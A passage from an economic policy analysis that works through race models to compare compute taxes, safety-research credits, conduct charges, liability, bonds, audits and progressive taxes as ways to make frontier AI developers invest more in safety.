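r_C·C = σβ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d)z].

Dividing the first condition by the second gives the mix:

S/C = (r_C/r_S) × α(q + d)z / (β[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d)z]).

A uniform tax multiplies the prices of capability and safety by the same number, so their ratio, r_C/r_S, stays the same. The tax can therefore change the mix of the two only indirectly, through z. A tax on capability compute raises r_C/r_S directly. The mix then changes by less than the tax, because a safer developer has a smaller z and gains less from further precautions.

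In the earlier example with θ = 1, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of causing no disaster and buys 0.67 units of safety compute for each unit of capability compute. A 100 per cent tax on capability compute would double this ratio to 1.33 if z stayed the same. But z falls from 20 to 17 per cent, so the ratio rises only to 1.02.

| Chance that neither developer causes a disaster | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
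|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 20% tax on all compute | 64.5% | 64% | 63.1% |
| 20% tax on capability compute | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| 100% tax on all compute | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| 100% tax on capability compute | 68% | 69% | 67% |

The conditions and figures follow from the equations of Jensen and colleagues, who don't separate the two prices. A government using a uniform tax needs to know whether θ is above or below α/β, but one using the split tax doesn't, at least in these examples. The gains are still modest, at about one percentage point for a 20 per cent tax.

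### An exemption or a credit?

Exempting safety compute from a compute tax is the same as taxing only capability compute. A credit for safety compute also changes the relative price, by making safety compute cheaper. With θ = 1, a 25 per cent credit and a 33 per cent tax on capability compute produce the same relative price and the same level of safety, but they have opposite effects on speed.

| | 33% tax on capability compute | 25% credit for safety compute |
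|---|---|---|
| Chance that neither developer causes a disaster | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Change in safety compute | −4% | +29% |
| Change in capability compute | −19% | +8% |

The credit increases capability compute because a safer race makes winning more valuable. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this increase has no further downside because the model doesn't include time. If safety also improves with time, as in Gan's model, the extra speed offsets some of the credit's benefit.

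The main proposal for a credit comes from *Racing to Safety* (2026), an SMU Law Review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, and they see it as an advantage that this would not slow development. They estimate that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, and they think rules that hold back only American firms have little political chance. Their plan combines a credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

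Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, compares the research credit with the one in America's Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded work on rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, he argues, and the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. A safety credit would do the same when a research director allocates the next cluster of chips. This argument about relative prices fits the equations above. The customers' incentive would instead raise the reward for being safe, without anyone having to classify the developer's compute. In Arbel's example, a business would get a 10 per cent credit on each token it bought from a certified system.

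A tax credit for safety research lowers its price relative to capability research by less than the credit's full rate, because capability research also gets tax relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, research is the most favoured type of investment in the federal tax code. Suppose that capability work gets a 10 per cent credit and safety work gets 25 per cent in total. Safety work then becomes about 17 per cent cheaper relative to capability work. OpenAI has asked the Treasury to modernise a computer-related rule in the general R&D credit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). If that change made more capability work eligible, a safety credit would have to be larger to have the same effect.

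Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25 per cent credit of this kind. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *tech advocates push ai tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The spending condition is meant to reward additional work, but it would hardly constrain a frontier developer. If a developer's research budget quadrupled in a year, its safety spending would rise even if safety's share of the budget fell from 6 to 1.6 per cent. A condition on that share would be stricter.

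Both the exemption and the credit depend on telling safety work from capability work. Suppose each unit of exempt safety compute also does k units' worth of capability work. Some overlap is good news, because a developer that moves a unit of compute into safety then gives up only 1 − k units of capability. But if k is large, the exempt work becomes the cheaper way to build a stronger system. Under a tax at rate m, that happens once k exceeds 1/(1 + m), even if the developer cares nothing for safety:

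- With a 20 per cent tax, the limit is 0.83.
- With a 100 per cent tax, it is 0.5.
- With a 25 per cent credit and no tax, it is 0.75.

A higher tax shifts the mix further toward safety, but it makes the exemption more vulnerable to overlap between safety and speed. The list of qualifying research also matters, because ARI's eight areas include data privacy and AI governance as well as alignment, so some of the credit would pay for work with little bearing on catastrophe.

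Arbel accepts that safety benchmarks often track general capability. He argues that labs already have every incentive to invest in capability, so redirecting a modest safety subsidy towards it would make no economic sense. That may be true of elaborate schemes, but a lab can claim the credit without redirecting anything, for dual-purpose work it would have done anyway. This costs the government money and doesn't change the lab's choices.

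### Charging for conduct

To charge developers for unsafe conduct, a government has to judge how each developer behaves, but it doesn't have to sort compute into two kinds. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study sanctions and rewards based on conduct, using a version of their earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe developers.

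Two developers race for a prize worth B, which takes W steps to reach. In each round they also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed v, but risks losing everything to a setback, as before. Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000. If unsafe work is 50 per cent faster and the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, the average payoffs per round, calculated from their formulas, are:

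| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 61 | 30.8 |

Two safe developers each get 50 from the prize and 2 from the market, less the cost of 1. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe developer would take. That would be worth 152.4 per round, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its earnings.

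The behaviour that does better on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe will spread. Here safe developers average 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9, so unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off, as it does throughout the middle range described earlier. When the prize is large relative to market income, that range runs from 1 − 1/v to 1 − 1/(3v), or from 33 to 78 per cent when v = 1.5, as given earlier.

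Han and colleagues then add a developer that is always safe and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. The sanction also slows the developer that imposes it, but it can make safe behaviour more common even when both lose the same amount of speed. In that case, if the sanction stops the unsafe developer completely, sanctioning developers have the advantage throughout the middle range, from 33 per cent upwards. If it takes away only three quarters of the unsafe developer's speed, they have the advantage above about 56 per cent.

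A rewarding developer is also always safe, but it slows itself down to speed up safe rivals. This helps against unsafe developers only if the boost is larger than the slowdown. A boost of 1 with a slowdown of 0.5 lowers the upper threshold from 78 to 67 per cent. Rewarding developers stay rare because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. However, rewarding developers can still displace unsafe ones before ordinary safe developers replace them.

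In the middle range, sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards, except when rewards take a lot from the developer giving them but have an even larger effect. Below 33 per cent, sanctions can stop developers from taking risks that are worth taking. With a 20 per cent chance of a setback, two unsafe developers average 61.6 and two safe ones only 51. A powerful sanction that takes little from the developer imposing it can still stop unsafe development, because that developer slows its rival enough to win the prize. Rewards don't slow unsafe developers. Even if developers who give rewards become established, safe developers who give none replace them, and unsafe developers then overtake the safe ones. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

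Jensen and colleagues summarise this line of work as a comparison of government taxes and subsidies, but in this model rival developers impose the sanctions, and they act on speed. A tax is easy to add. Let the government take a share t of everything an unsafe developer earns. Safe behaviour then spreads when the chance of a setback exceeds

1 − 1/(3v(1 − t)).

At t = 2/3 this equals 1 − 1/v, the point where safety becomes better for the developers as a group. A lower rate leaves some harmful risk-taking in place, and a higher one suppresses some that would have benefited them. This assumes that the government always detects unsafe conduct and doesn't waste the revenue. Under those assumptions, a tax suppresses useful risks only if its rate is too high.

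"Useful" again counts only the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster would also kill bystanders, the right charge is above two thirds.

Other conditions change how much a sanction is needed. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. In long races, developers can also be too cautious, staying safe when the risk is low enough to be worth taking, and a charge on unsafe conduct would make that problem worse.

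There is still only weak evidence that people respond to private risk as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players made fewer unsafe choices at the highest level of private risk, but the regression estimates have wide margins of error. Falling behind also led players to make more unsafe choices, so a tax might deter a leader more than a developer trying to catch up. Language models may be a poor substitute for human players in such tests. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses a race with the same market payoffs, finds that frontier models adopt more extreme strategies than people do.

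The tax-law version of a conduct charge is weaker than the one in the formula. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers, so a developer could lose no more than the benefits it had received. A benefit worth 25 per cent of a small safety budget is far less than a charge of two thirds of the prize.

Overlap between safety and performance causes a different problem for a conduct charge. If some precautions also make a system better, a careful developer may be as fast as a reckless one. An authority that treated rapid progress as a sign of unsafe conduct would then penalize the careful developers it wanted to encourage.

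### Could a tax on chips pay for safety research?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and use the revenue for safety research. He doesn't answer the question, but his model gives an idea of how much money such research could justify. Society should raise spending until

share spent on safety / share left for consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

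Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk of extinction and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the best level of spending is 1.8 per cent of GDP. In Jones's full baseline, where unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, it is 15.8 per cent for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the average is 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them the best level is zero, because the risk is tiny or the research doesn't reduce it enough. These figures all leave out the value of future generations' lives.

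Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that safety spending should be at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. A tax on frontier developers would raise much less. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would owe about $3.6 billion a year under a 20 per cent compute tax, or about 1 per cent of Jones's minimum.

But the revenue would be large compared with what developers now spend on safety. Suppose a developer has 94 units of capability compute and 6 of safety compute, and the government puts a 20 per cent tax on capability compute. If the developer's capability budget stays the same, it can buy 78.3 units and pays the price of the other 15.7 in tax. The government could use that money to buy more than two and a half times as much safety compute as the developer has.

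Some of the money would replace what the developer would have spent anyway. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a gift of safety compute doesn't change the total amount a developer wants, so the developer buys one unit less for each unit it receives. If it would otherwise have bought 6 units, a gift of 5 would add nothing. A gift of 15.7 would raise the total from 6 to 15.7, because the developer would buy none itself.

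Public research that every developer can use has a similar limit. Suppose it doubled the odds of avoiding a disaster at any given level of compute. In the example with θ = 1, the chance that neither developer causes one would rise from 64 to 79 per cent if they changed nothing else. But each would cut its safety compute by 19 per cent and buy 38 per cent more capability compute, and the chance would rise only to 74 per cent. That is still more than the 100 per cent tax on capability compute achieved, so the research may well be worth funding. (These responses follow from the equations of Jensen and colleagues, not from Jones's model, which has no competing developers.)

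Safety research could lose its benefit if it also makes capability compute more productive. In those equations, a developer's odds depend on A/B^θ, where A is the productivity of safety compute and B the productivity of capability compute. If published research raises both by 10 per cent and θ = 1, the odds don't change. If θ is greater than 1, they get worse. The money would do the most good if it went to work that helps developers control systems but doesn't help build them. A government can choose such projects when it awards grants, but under a tax credit the developer chooses and the tax office can only accept or reject the claim.

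### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

These comparisons leave out the compute that serves customers, which could also be moved to safety. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines which uses of compute should be cut to make room for safety. His regulator sets a lab's compute shares directly and seeks the largest reduction in hazard for a given loss of customer services. The model has no tax, but its result is relevant to what a tax should cover.

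The regulator starts from the earlier full-speed split of 50 per cent research, 5 per cent safety and 45 per cent customers, and lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would receive during the takeoff period. If customers provide all the extra compute at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to 14.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the lab does more of its safety research early, the probability falls to 51 per cent, with no delay in capability. In the scenario where the probability starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. These figures are scenario results, not forecasts.

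Early safety research reduces more of the future danger, and customers give up less for it because compute and models are still at their weakest. In Gan's best schedule, safety gets more than a third of compute at the start and falls back to 5 per cent by the midpoint of the capability index. A constant tax credit wouldn't encourage that pattern, but one that started high and fell as systems improved would come closer.

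Taking compute for safety from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Once safety's share is 14.8 per cent, a further unit of safety compute taken from research cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than one taken from customers. But taking it from research also delays the point when the lab finishes and can turn its research chips over to customers. Gan finds that research is the better source only if customers would get less than 63.5 per cent of compute after the lab finishes or, equivalently, if finishing would raise the value of their services by less than 34 per cent.

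| | Customers' share after the finish | Gain in services from finishing | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed research chips can serve customers | 95% | 64% | Customers |
| Freed research chips can't serve customers | 45% | 13% | Capability research |

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, research becomes the better source of compute even when every freed chip can serve customers, because a lab with that much research compute loses little time by giving some up. According to the accounts mentioned earlier, at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from research, though that figure includes spending on free users and internal work. Research also becomes the better source if the regulator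 is willing to take more than about 30 per cent of customers' services during the takeoff.

The government has to choose which compute to tax. A tax on capability research compute alone makes safety cheaper relative to research but not relative to serving customers, so a developer may move some of its research compute to customers instead of safety. A tax on all compute except safety makes safety cheaper relative to both. This broader tax is better when compute should be taken from customers, while the narrower tax is better for a lab with Anthropic's accounts. Under either tax, the developer decides how to split compute between research and customers, and it will protect whichever use earns it more.

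Overlap does less damage in Gan's model than in the tax examples, because his regulator controls the shares. If safety work also advances capability, a given safety share causes less delay and customers lose less service, so the regulator could have set a higher share. Gan tests fixed rules against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without overlap, with the same 11.5 per cent limit on lost services, a rule chosen in advance keeps the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed rule for that version. With overlap, and with freed chips going to customers, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether the two kinds of work overlap would close that gap completely, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

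## What can a tax do when safety effort cannot be seen?

Gan's regulator can set each lab's safety share because it can see how the lab uses its chips. A tax office usually can't see this. Its invoices for chips, electricity and cloud services don't show whether a developer tested its system properly or fixed the faults it found. The harm depends on that care as well as on how capable the system is. A tax on compute is an imperfect way to tax capability, and it mostly fails to account for care.

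### One rate for two developers

Suppose that two developers each use 100 units of compute. The careful one causes 0.10 of expected harm to the public per unit, and the careless one causes 0.50. Each would use 10 units less for every 0.10 added to the price. (The numbers are illustrative and leave out the rivalry between them.)

A corrective tax should charge the careful developer 0.10 a unit and the careless one 0.50. If the tax office can't tell them apart and charges both 0.30, both cut their compute by 30 units, when the careful developer should cut 10 and the careless one 50.

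The careless developer could take the same precautions as its rival for 0.15 a unit, and they would be worth taking because they would reduce the harm by 0.40 a unit. But the developer's tax depends only on how much compute it uses, so precautions don't lower its tax and it doesn't take them. The careful developer has no reason to improve either, and any precaution that uses compute raises its tax.

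| Charge | Careful developer's compute | Careless developer's compute | Harm to the public | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.30 a unit for both | 70 | 70 | 42 | 9 |
| 0.10 for one and 0.50 for the other, whatever they do | 90 | 50 | 34 | 13 |
| The harm each one actually does | 90 | 75 | 16.5 | 28.6 |

The net gain is the reduction in harm minus both the cost of precautions and the value of the compute the developers give up. The single rate achieves about 70 per cent of the net gain from two fixed rates, but less than a third of the net gain from a charge on actual harm. Most of the difference comes from precautions that the careless developer takes only in the last row.

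Some European taxes on industrial effluent have had the same fault. Governments calculated them from an assumed industry-wide rate of pollution per unit of output, so a factory that cleaned up its own effluent paid as much as before.

### Setting the single rate

In the example, 0.30 is the best single rate because both developers respond equally to the price. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) gives the general rule and applies it to congested facilities. The surcharge should be an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to the price. If the careless developer cut its compute three times as much as the careful one, the best rate would be 0.40. If it cut only a third as much, the best rate would be 0.20.

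Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of teaching notes on Diamond's article, puts the idea as "we care more about dirty, fast cars". Under this rule, a government should tax AI developers at a low rate if the least careful ones have so much money that they would hardly react. The tax would do little to reduce the large harm they would cause and would mainly slow the others.

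Struyven adds that Diamond's best surcharge can be zero or negative. This could happen in a race. If a tax made the careful developer cut 10 units of compute and the careless one responded to that cut by adding 5, total compute would fall but the harm would rise by 1.5. For those responses, Diamond's formula gives a rate of −0.30, which is a subsidy.

Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct versus indirect remedies for externalities*, start from the same difficulty. The full optimum generally needs a different tax rate for each person, which may cost too much to administer. They therefore consider taxing or subsidising substitutes and complements of the harmful good. For example, a city that can't catch every drunk driver can still subsidise late buses. In AI, a government might tax the fast networking equipment that joins chips into large training clusters, which would fall more on training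 than on serving customers. It might also subsidise independent safety testing. Neither measure requires the tax office to see how careful a developer is, but the weaker the link between the related good and the danger, the less either measure helps.

### Can a tax on speed produce care?

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in employment, where a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores, for instance, may spend less time on anything the test doesn't cover. A larger bonus makes this worse. An employer who wants more of the unmeasured work can get it by paying less for the measured work, because the worker then has less reason to neglect the rest.

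The market already pays AI developers well for speed, so a tax that lowers this reward might lead them to take more care even if nobody measures care. Write x for a developer's speed and y for its care. A unit of speed is worth 10 to the developer, a unit of care is worth 7, and together they cost it

½x² + ½y² + kxy.

When k is positive, speed and care compete for the same people and equipment, so more of one makes the other harder. With k = 0.5, the developer chooses a speed of 8.7 and care of 2.7. A tax of 1 on each unit of speed lowers speed to 7.3 and raises care to 3.3. When k is negative, speed and care help each other, and the same tax reduces both. With k = −0.5, care falls from 16 to 15.3. (The cost function is a simple case of the kind Holmström and Milgrom use, and the tax is an addition.)

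A compute tax is less precise than a tax on speed because care also uses compute. If a unit of care uses m times as much compute as a unit of speed, the tax raises care only when m is less than k. With k = 0.5, a unit of care must use less than half as much compute as a unit of speed. This may be true of work such as reading a model's outputs for signs of deception, but probably not of large-scale monitoring.

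### When other costs become safety costs

A government could instead ask developers to report their safety work and tax them less for it, as with the credits and exemptions discussed earlier. The best evidence on how firms report spending that lowers their tax comes from a tax break for research in China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses administrative tax records to study firms that could get a large tax cut by spending enough on research and development.

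The programme, called InnoCom, lowered a firm's average rate of corporate income tax once it qualified. Chen and colleagues explain in a 2017 summary that a firm had to spend more than a certain fraction of its sales on research, and that the fraction depended on the size of its sales. A small change in reported research could therefore bring a large reward. Take a firm with sales of 1,000, a taxable profit of 100 and 25 of real research. If the threshold is 3 per cent and crossing it cuts the tax rate by ten percentage points, the firm saves 10 in tax by calling 5 of its office costs research. (These figures are made up for illustration.)

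Reported research rose significantly, but part of the rise was ordinary expenses, such as administrative costs, relabelled as research. Chen and colleagues use a structural model to estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2 per cent of reported research. Such a model infers firms' hidden choices from assumptions about how they weigh costs and benefits. The tax break also produced some real research, and Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling research would raise a firm's productivity by 9 per cent.

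If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, a reported safety share of 25 per cent of compute would be a real share of about 19 per cent. Safety research has diminishing returns in Gan's model, so this would slow safety learning by only about 9 per cent. But the other 6 per cent of compute could go to capability research while counting as safety.

The Chinese figure could be too high or too low for AI. A tax credit that rises in proportion to spending gives less reason to cheat than a threshold does. Frontier developers are also few enough that a government could audit each one closely, and computer logs may be harder to fake than an expense category. But an auditor can usually tell office rent from research, while safety work is harder to separate from capability work because the two overlap.

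### Would perfect sight be enough?

Being able to see safety effort wouldn't solve the whole problem, because labs in Gan's model race faster when a rule raises their safety share. The table compares what the same safety shares achieve with and without a common rule on speed.

| Safety share | Racing labs' research share | Catastrophe probability when labs race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on speed |
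|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety knowledge makes the remaining hazard smaller, so another month of delay removes less of it. The reduction then falls below the 8.3 per cent of hazard that a racing lab requires before it will wait, so the lab speeds up. If the labs kept research at 50 per cent of compute, a safety share of 25 per cent would lower the risk from 75 to about 46 per cent, according to a calculation from Gan's equations. The faster race raises the risk to 53.6 per cent, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

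They probably wouldn't give up that much in practice, because racing this fast would leave no compute for paying customers. Still, the last column suggests that speed matters much more than safety effort in this scenario. Once a common rule slows the labs, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk by less than two percentage points. Even a government that could enforce safety effort perfectly would therefore still want a way to reduce speed.

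### Charging for the disaster itself

Another way around the measurement problem is to ignore effort and charge for harm when it happens. Developers already lose something in a disaster, but preemption games, in which each player decides when to act and benefits from acting first, show why fear of that loss might not make them wait.

Two developers each have a system ready to deploy, which costs 10. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system is safe, and then the first to deploy earns 100 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, a disaster costs each of them 1,000. If one waits, the other deploys an equally risky system. The developer that goes first therefore expects

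0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −20.

The one that waits expects −0.1 × 1,000 = −100. Deploying loses money on average, but waiting loses more. If the disaster cost 2,000 instead, the payoffs would be −120 for deploying and −200 for waiting, and the advantage of going first would still be 80. The shared loss is in both payoffs and cancels out, so making the disaster worse doesn't make anybody wait.

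A penalty that only the deploying developer pays doesn't cancel out. If the developer owes 800 when its system proves unsafe, its expected payoff drops by 80, to −100, and it no longer gains by going first. To make the developers wait whenever waiting is better for them jointly, whatever the prize, the penalty must be twice what each loses in a disaster. Here that is 2,000, because each developer would lose 1,000. With that penalty, neither deploys unless the prize is above about 233, the point at which deployment starts to benefit them jointly. Counting the public's losses would raise the right penalty further.

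Sharing the prize can also remove the incentive to rush, as it did in the patent race. With a prize of 100, the developers would wait if the loser received about 44 of it, and nobody would have to judge whose system was safe.

The loss cancels only on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. If both developers would get zero by holding back, one that thought its rival was more than 80 per cent likely to hold back would do better to hold back too, even without a penalty. In Gan's model the loss doesn't cancel either, because a lab that slows down reduces the total hazard.

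A developer can be harder to deter if it believes its rival's system is less safe than its own. If it thinks its own system is 90 per cent safe and its rival's only 85 per cent, it expects to lose 150 by waiting. Its advantage from going first grows to 130, and the penalty needed to stop it rises from 800 to 1,300. A larger potential disaster then makes it more eager to deploy, because it believes it is protecting the world from its rival.

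### A firm that can't pay

A penalty of 800 deters a firm only if the firm can pay it. If the firm is worth 300, bankruptcy limits its payment to 300, so it faces an expected cost of 30 instead of 80 and deploys anyway. If a disaster kills everybody, nobody is left to pay or collect the penalty. Liability is therefore most useful for severe accidents that the firm and the courts survive.

A government could take the money beforehand by requiring a developer to put a bond into an account the developer doesn't control. The developer would lose the bond if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because this loss would be certain, a bond of 80 would deter as much as a 10 per cent chance of paying 800, and the firm worth 300 could afford it. The bond works much like a bottle deposit, which the shop refunds when the bottle is returned, so nobody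 has to watch for littering. But somebody still has to decide whether the developer has earned its certificate, which requires judging the care that the tax office couldn't see.

### Audits and fines

An imperfect audit can still encourage care if a careless developer expects to pay more in fines than a careful one. Suppose skipping precautions saves a developer $100 million, and an audit catches 60 per cent of careless developers but wrongly fails 10 per cent of careful ones. Carelessness then raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, so a fine above $200 million makes care worthwhile. With a fine of about that size, a careful developer would expect to pay about $20 million despite taking precautions, but this is still less than a careless one would expect to pay. Under a compute tax, both would pay the same amount for the same chips.

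Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models audits, fines and subsidies in an AI supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. Accidents, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, cost these firms money. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. When the firms do some of this training themselves, they bring the total level of safety training to

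(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where b is how much accidents cost, λ is the price of safety training, A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how fast accidents fall as training increases.

With β = 1, fines that double the cost of accidents raise safety training by 41 per cent and lower the accident rate by 29 per cent. A subsidy that halves the price of safety training has the same effect, though the government has to pay for it. (The percentages follow from Tsoy's formula.)

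Auditing the provider may not increase total safety training, because the firms can respond by doing less themselves. Suppose the firms want 100 units in total, and the provider supplies 40 of them. If an audit makes the provider supply 70, the firms cut their own contribution from 60 to 30 and the total stays at 100. The audit raises the total only if it requires more than 100 units from the provider. The firms can't offset a minimum standard for the finished product in this way. Tsoy warns that a strict standard, whether for the provider or the finished product, lowers profits and could make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market.

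Tsoy's model doesn't include a tax on tokens, but it can be used to work out what one would do. The tax would raise the cost of running an AI model, so firms would sell fewer tokens and have less to gain from making each one safer. If the tax reduced sales by 10 per cent, with β = 1, safety training would fall by about 5 per cent. Each token would be about 5 per cent more likely to cause an accident, but total accidents would still fall by about 5 per cent because there would be fewer tokens.

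Competition between the product firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an accident raises a firm's own costs and puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals. In most race models, competition has the opposite effect. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results are more useful for everyday faults than for a disaster that harms every developer at once.

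### When developers and regulators disagree

A tax on harm also works only if the developer takes the risk of harm seriously. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a harm of 100 at 10 per cent, while the developer puts it at 2 per cent. If the tax equals the harm, the developer should expect to pay 10 on average, but it expects to pay only 2. Multiplying the tax by five would correct this, but a second developer who agreed with the regulator about the risk would then expect to pay 50 and might withdraw a useful product.

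The regulator could charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That doesn't fully work in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues either, because the developer can first test its system on a limited group of users. An optimistic developer values this testing differently than the regulator does, because it expects the results to lower the regulator's estimate, and with it the later tax, by more than the regulator expects. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a corrective tax set in advance does reach the optimum in a later model by Gans. Their own result depends on developers having different, private beliefs.

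They propose that the regulator make two decisions instead of setting a tax. It first allows a full release or requires a trial, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. In the model, this reaches the social optimum without anyone having to know what the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that firms will sometimes run such a trial themselves.

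The recommendation has changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough. Testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap, even for developers who couldn't pay for all the harm they caused. The newer proposal assumes only one developer, so nobody loses a race by waiting for a trial to finish. It also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a trial would come too late for a system that was already dangerous during training.

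A fixed-rate compute tax avoids the disagreement about risk because optimists and pessimists pay the same known price for a chip. This makes it a dependable way to discourage large training runs, though it can't reward safety effort.

A tax could also pay for people who can judge how much effort companies put into safety. Faivre and Cen list funding for oversight as one of three reasons to tax AI, alongside correcting harm and redistributing gains. They note that many audit methods are still immature and that governments struggle to compete with companies for technical staff. A levy of 0.1 per cent on compute would hardly slow Anthropic down, and would raise about $18 million a year from that company alone at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026.

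## Who is slowed most, and does taxing the leader harder help?

Some developers can pay a compute tax and still buy as much compute as before, so a single rate can widen or narrow the leader's margin. A government could also narrow it deliberately by taxing the leader more than the others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the margin limits how much safety the leader can choose, so it matters a good deal who cuts back.

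### The developer that can't raise the money

In the earlier race, the leader has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.6 and rivalry e is 0.5. Suppose capability is proportional to compute and the government introduces a 20 per cent tax. The leader spends more to keep all its compute. The second team has a fixed budget, so its capability falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The leader's margin D grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and its highest safety, D/e, rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

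The first two rows of the table show this case. Like the other rows, they are calculated from the published formula, which includes no tax.

| | Leader | Second team | Margin D | Highest safety D/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 20% tax on both, and only the leader can pay it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 7% tax on the leader alone, which cuts its compute | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 70% |
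| A ceiling that holds both at the same level | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Anthropic could probably pay such a tax, which would have cost it about 11 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Lenders have also been willing to finance its data centres. Half-year accounts like Anthropic's are usually unaudited, and so is OpenAI's revenue run rate of over $40 billion a year.

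A smaller developer has less room to absorb a tax. Compute made up 62 per cent of Z.ai's expenses in 2025. If Z.ai had to pay a 20 per cent tax, could raise no more money and wanted to keep all its compute, it would have to cut everything else, including staff, by about a third. An American tax might not reach a Chinese company at all, however. Under the same conditions, Anthropic would have to cut everything else by about 23 per cent, but its revenue is growing so fast that it is unlikely to face them.

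A trailing developer may still have more money than the leader. It may belong to a company with large profits from other products, while the leader depends on investors who might lose patience. The tax would then narrow the lead. To predict whether a single rate would widen or narrow the lead, a government would need to know which developers can borrow, and that may change within months.

### A tax that falls on the front-runner

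A progressive compute tax charges a higher rate to developers that use more compute. The simplest version has a threshold below which developers pay no tax. If the leader is the only developer above the threshold and has to cut back, the tax narrows its lead. In the third row of the table, a 7 per cent tax lowers the leader's capability from 0.80 to 0.75, which removes a quarter of its lead and lowers its highest safety from 0.4 to 0.3.

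In the last row, the charge above the threshold is so high that both teams end up exactly at the threshold. Neither has a lead, so neither takes any precautions. Real developers with equal compute would still differ in their methods and staff, so some lead would probably survive. But a ceiling on compute does push developers closer together, and in this model the danger is greatest when they are closest.

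Like the earlier tax on the prize, a progressive tax on the winner's profits makes overtaking less attractive without changing the leader's margin. But a government that had already cut that margin to 0.15 would have to take 40 per cent of the prize to bring safety back to 0.4. So in this model, a government that wants to tax success does better to tax the winnings than the compute.

### Can holding back the favourite speed up the race?

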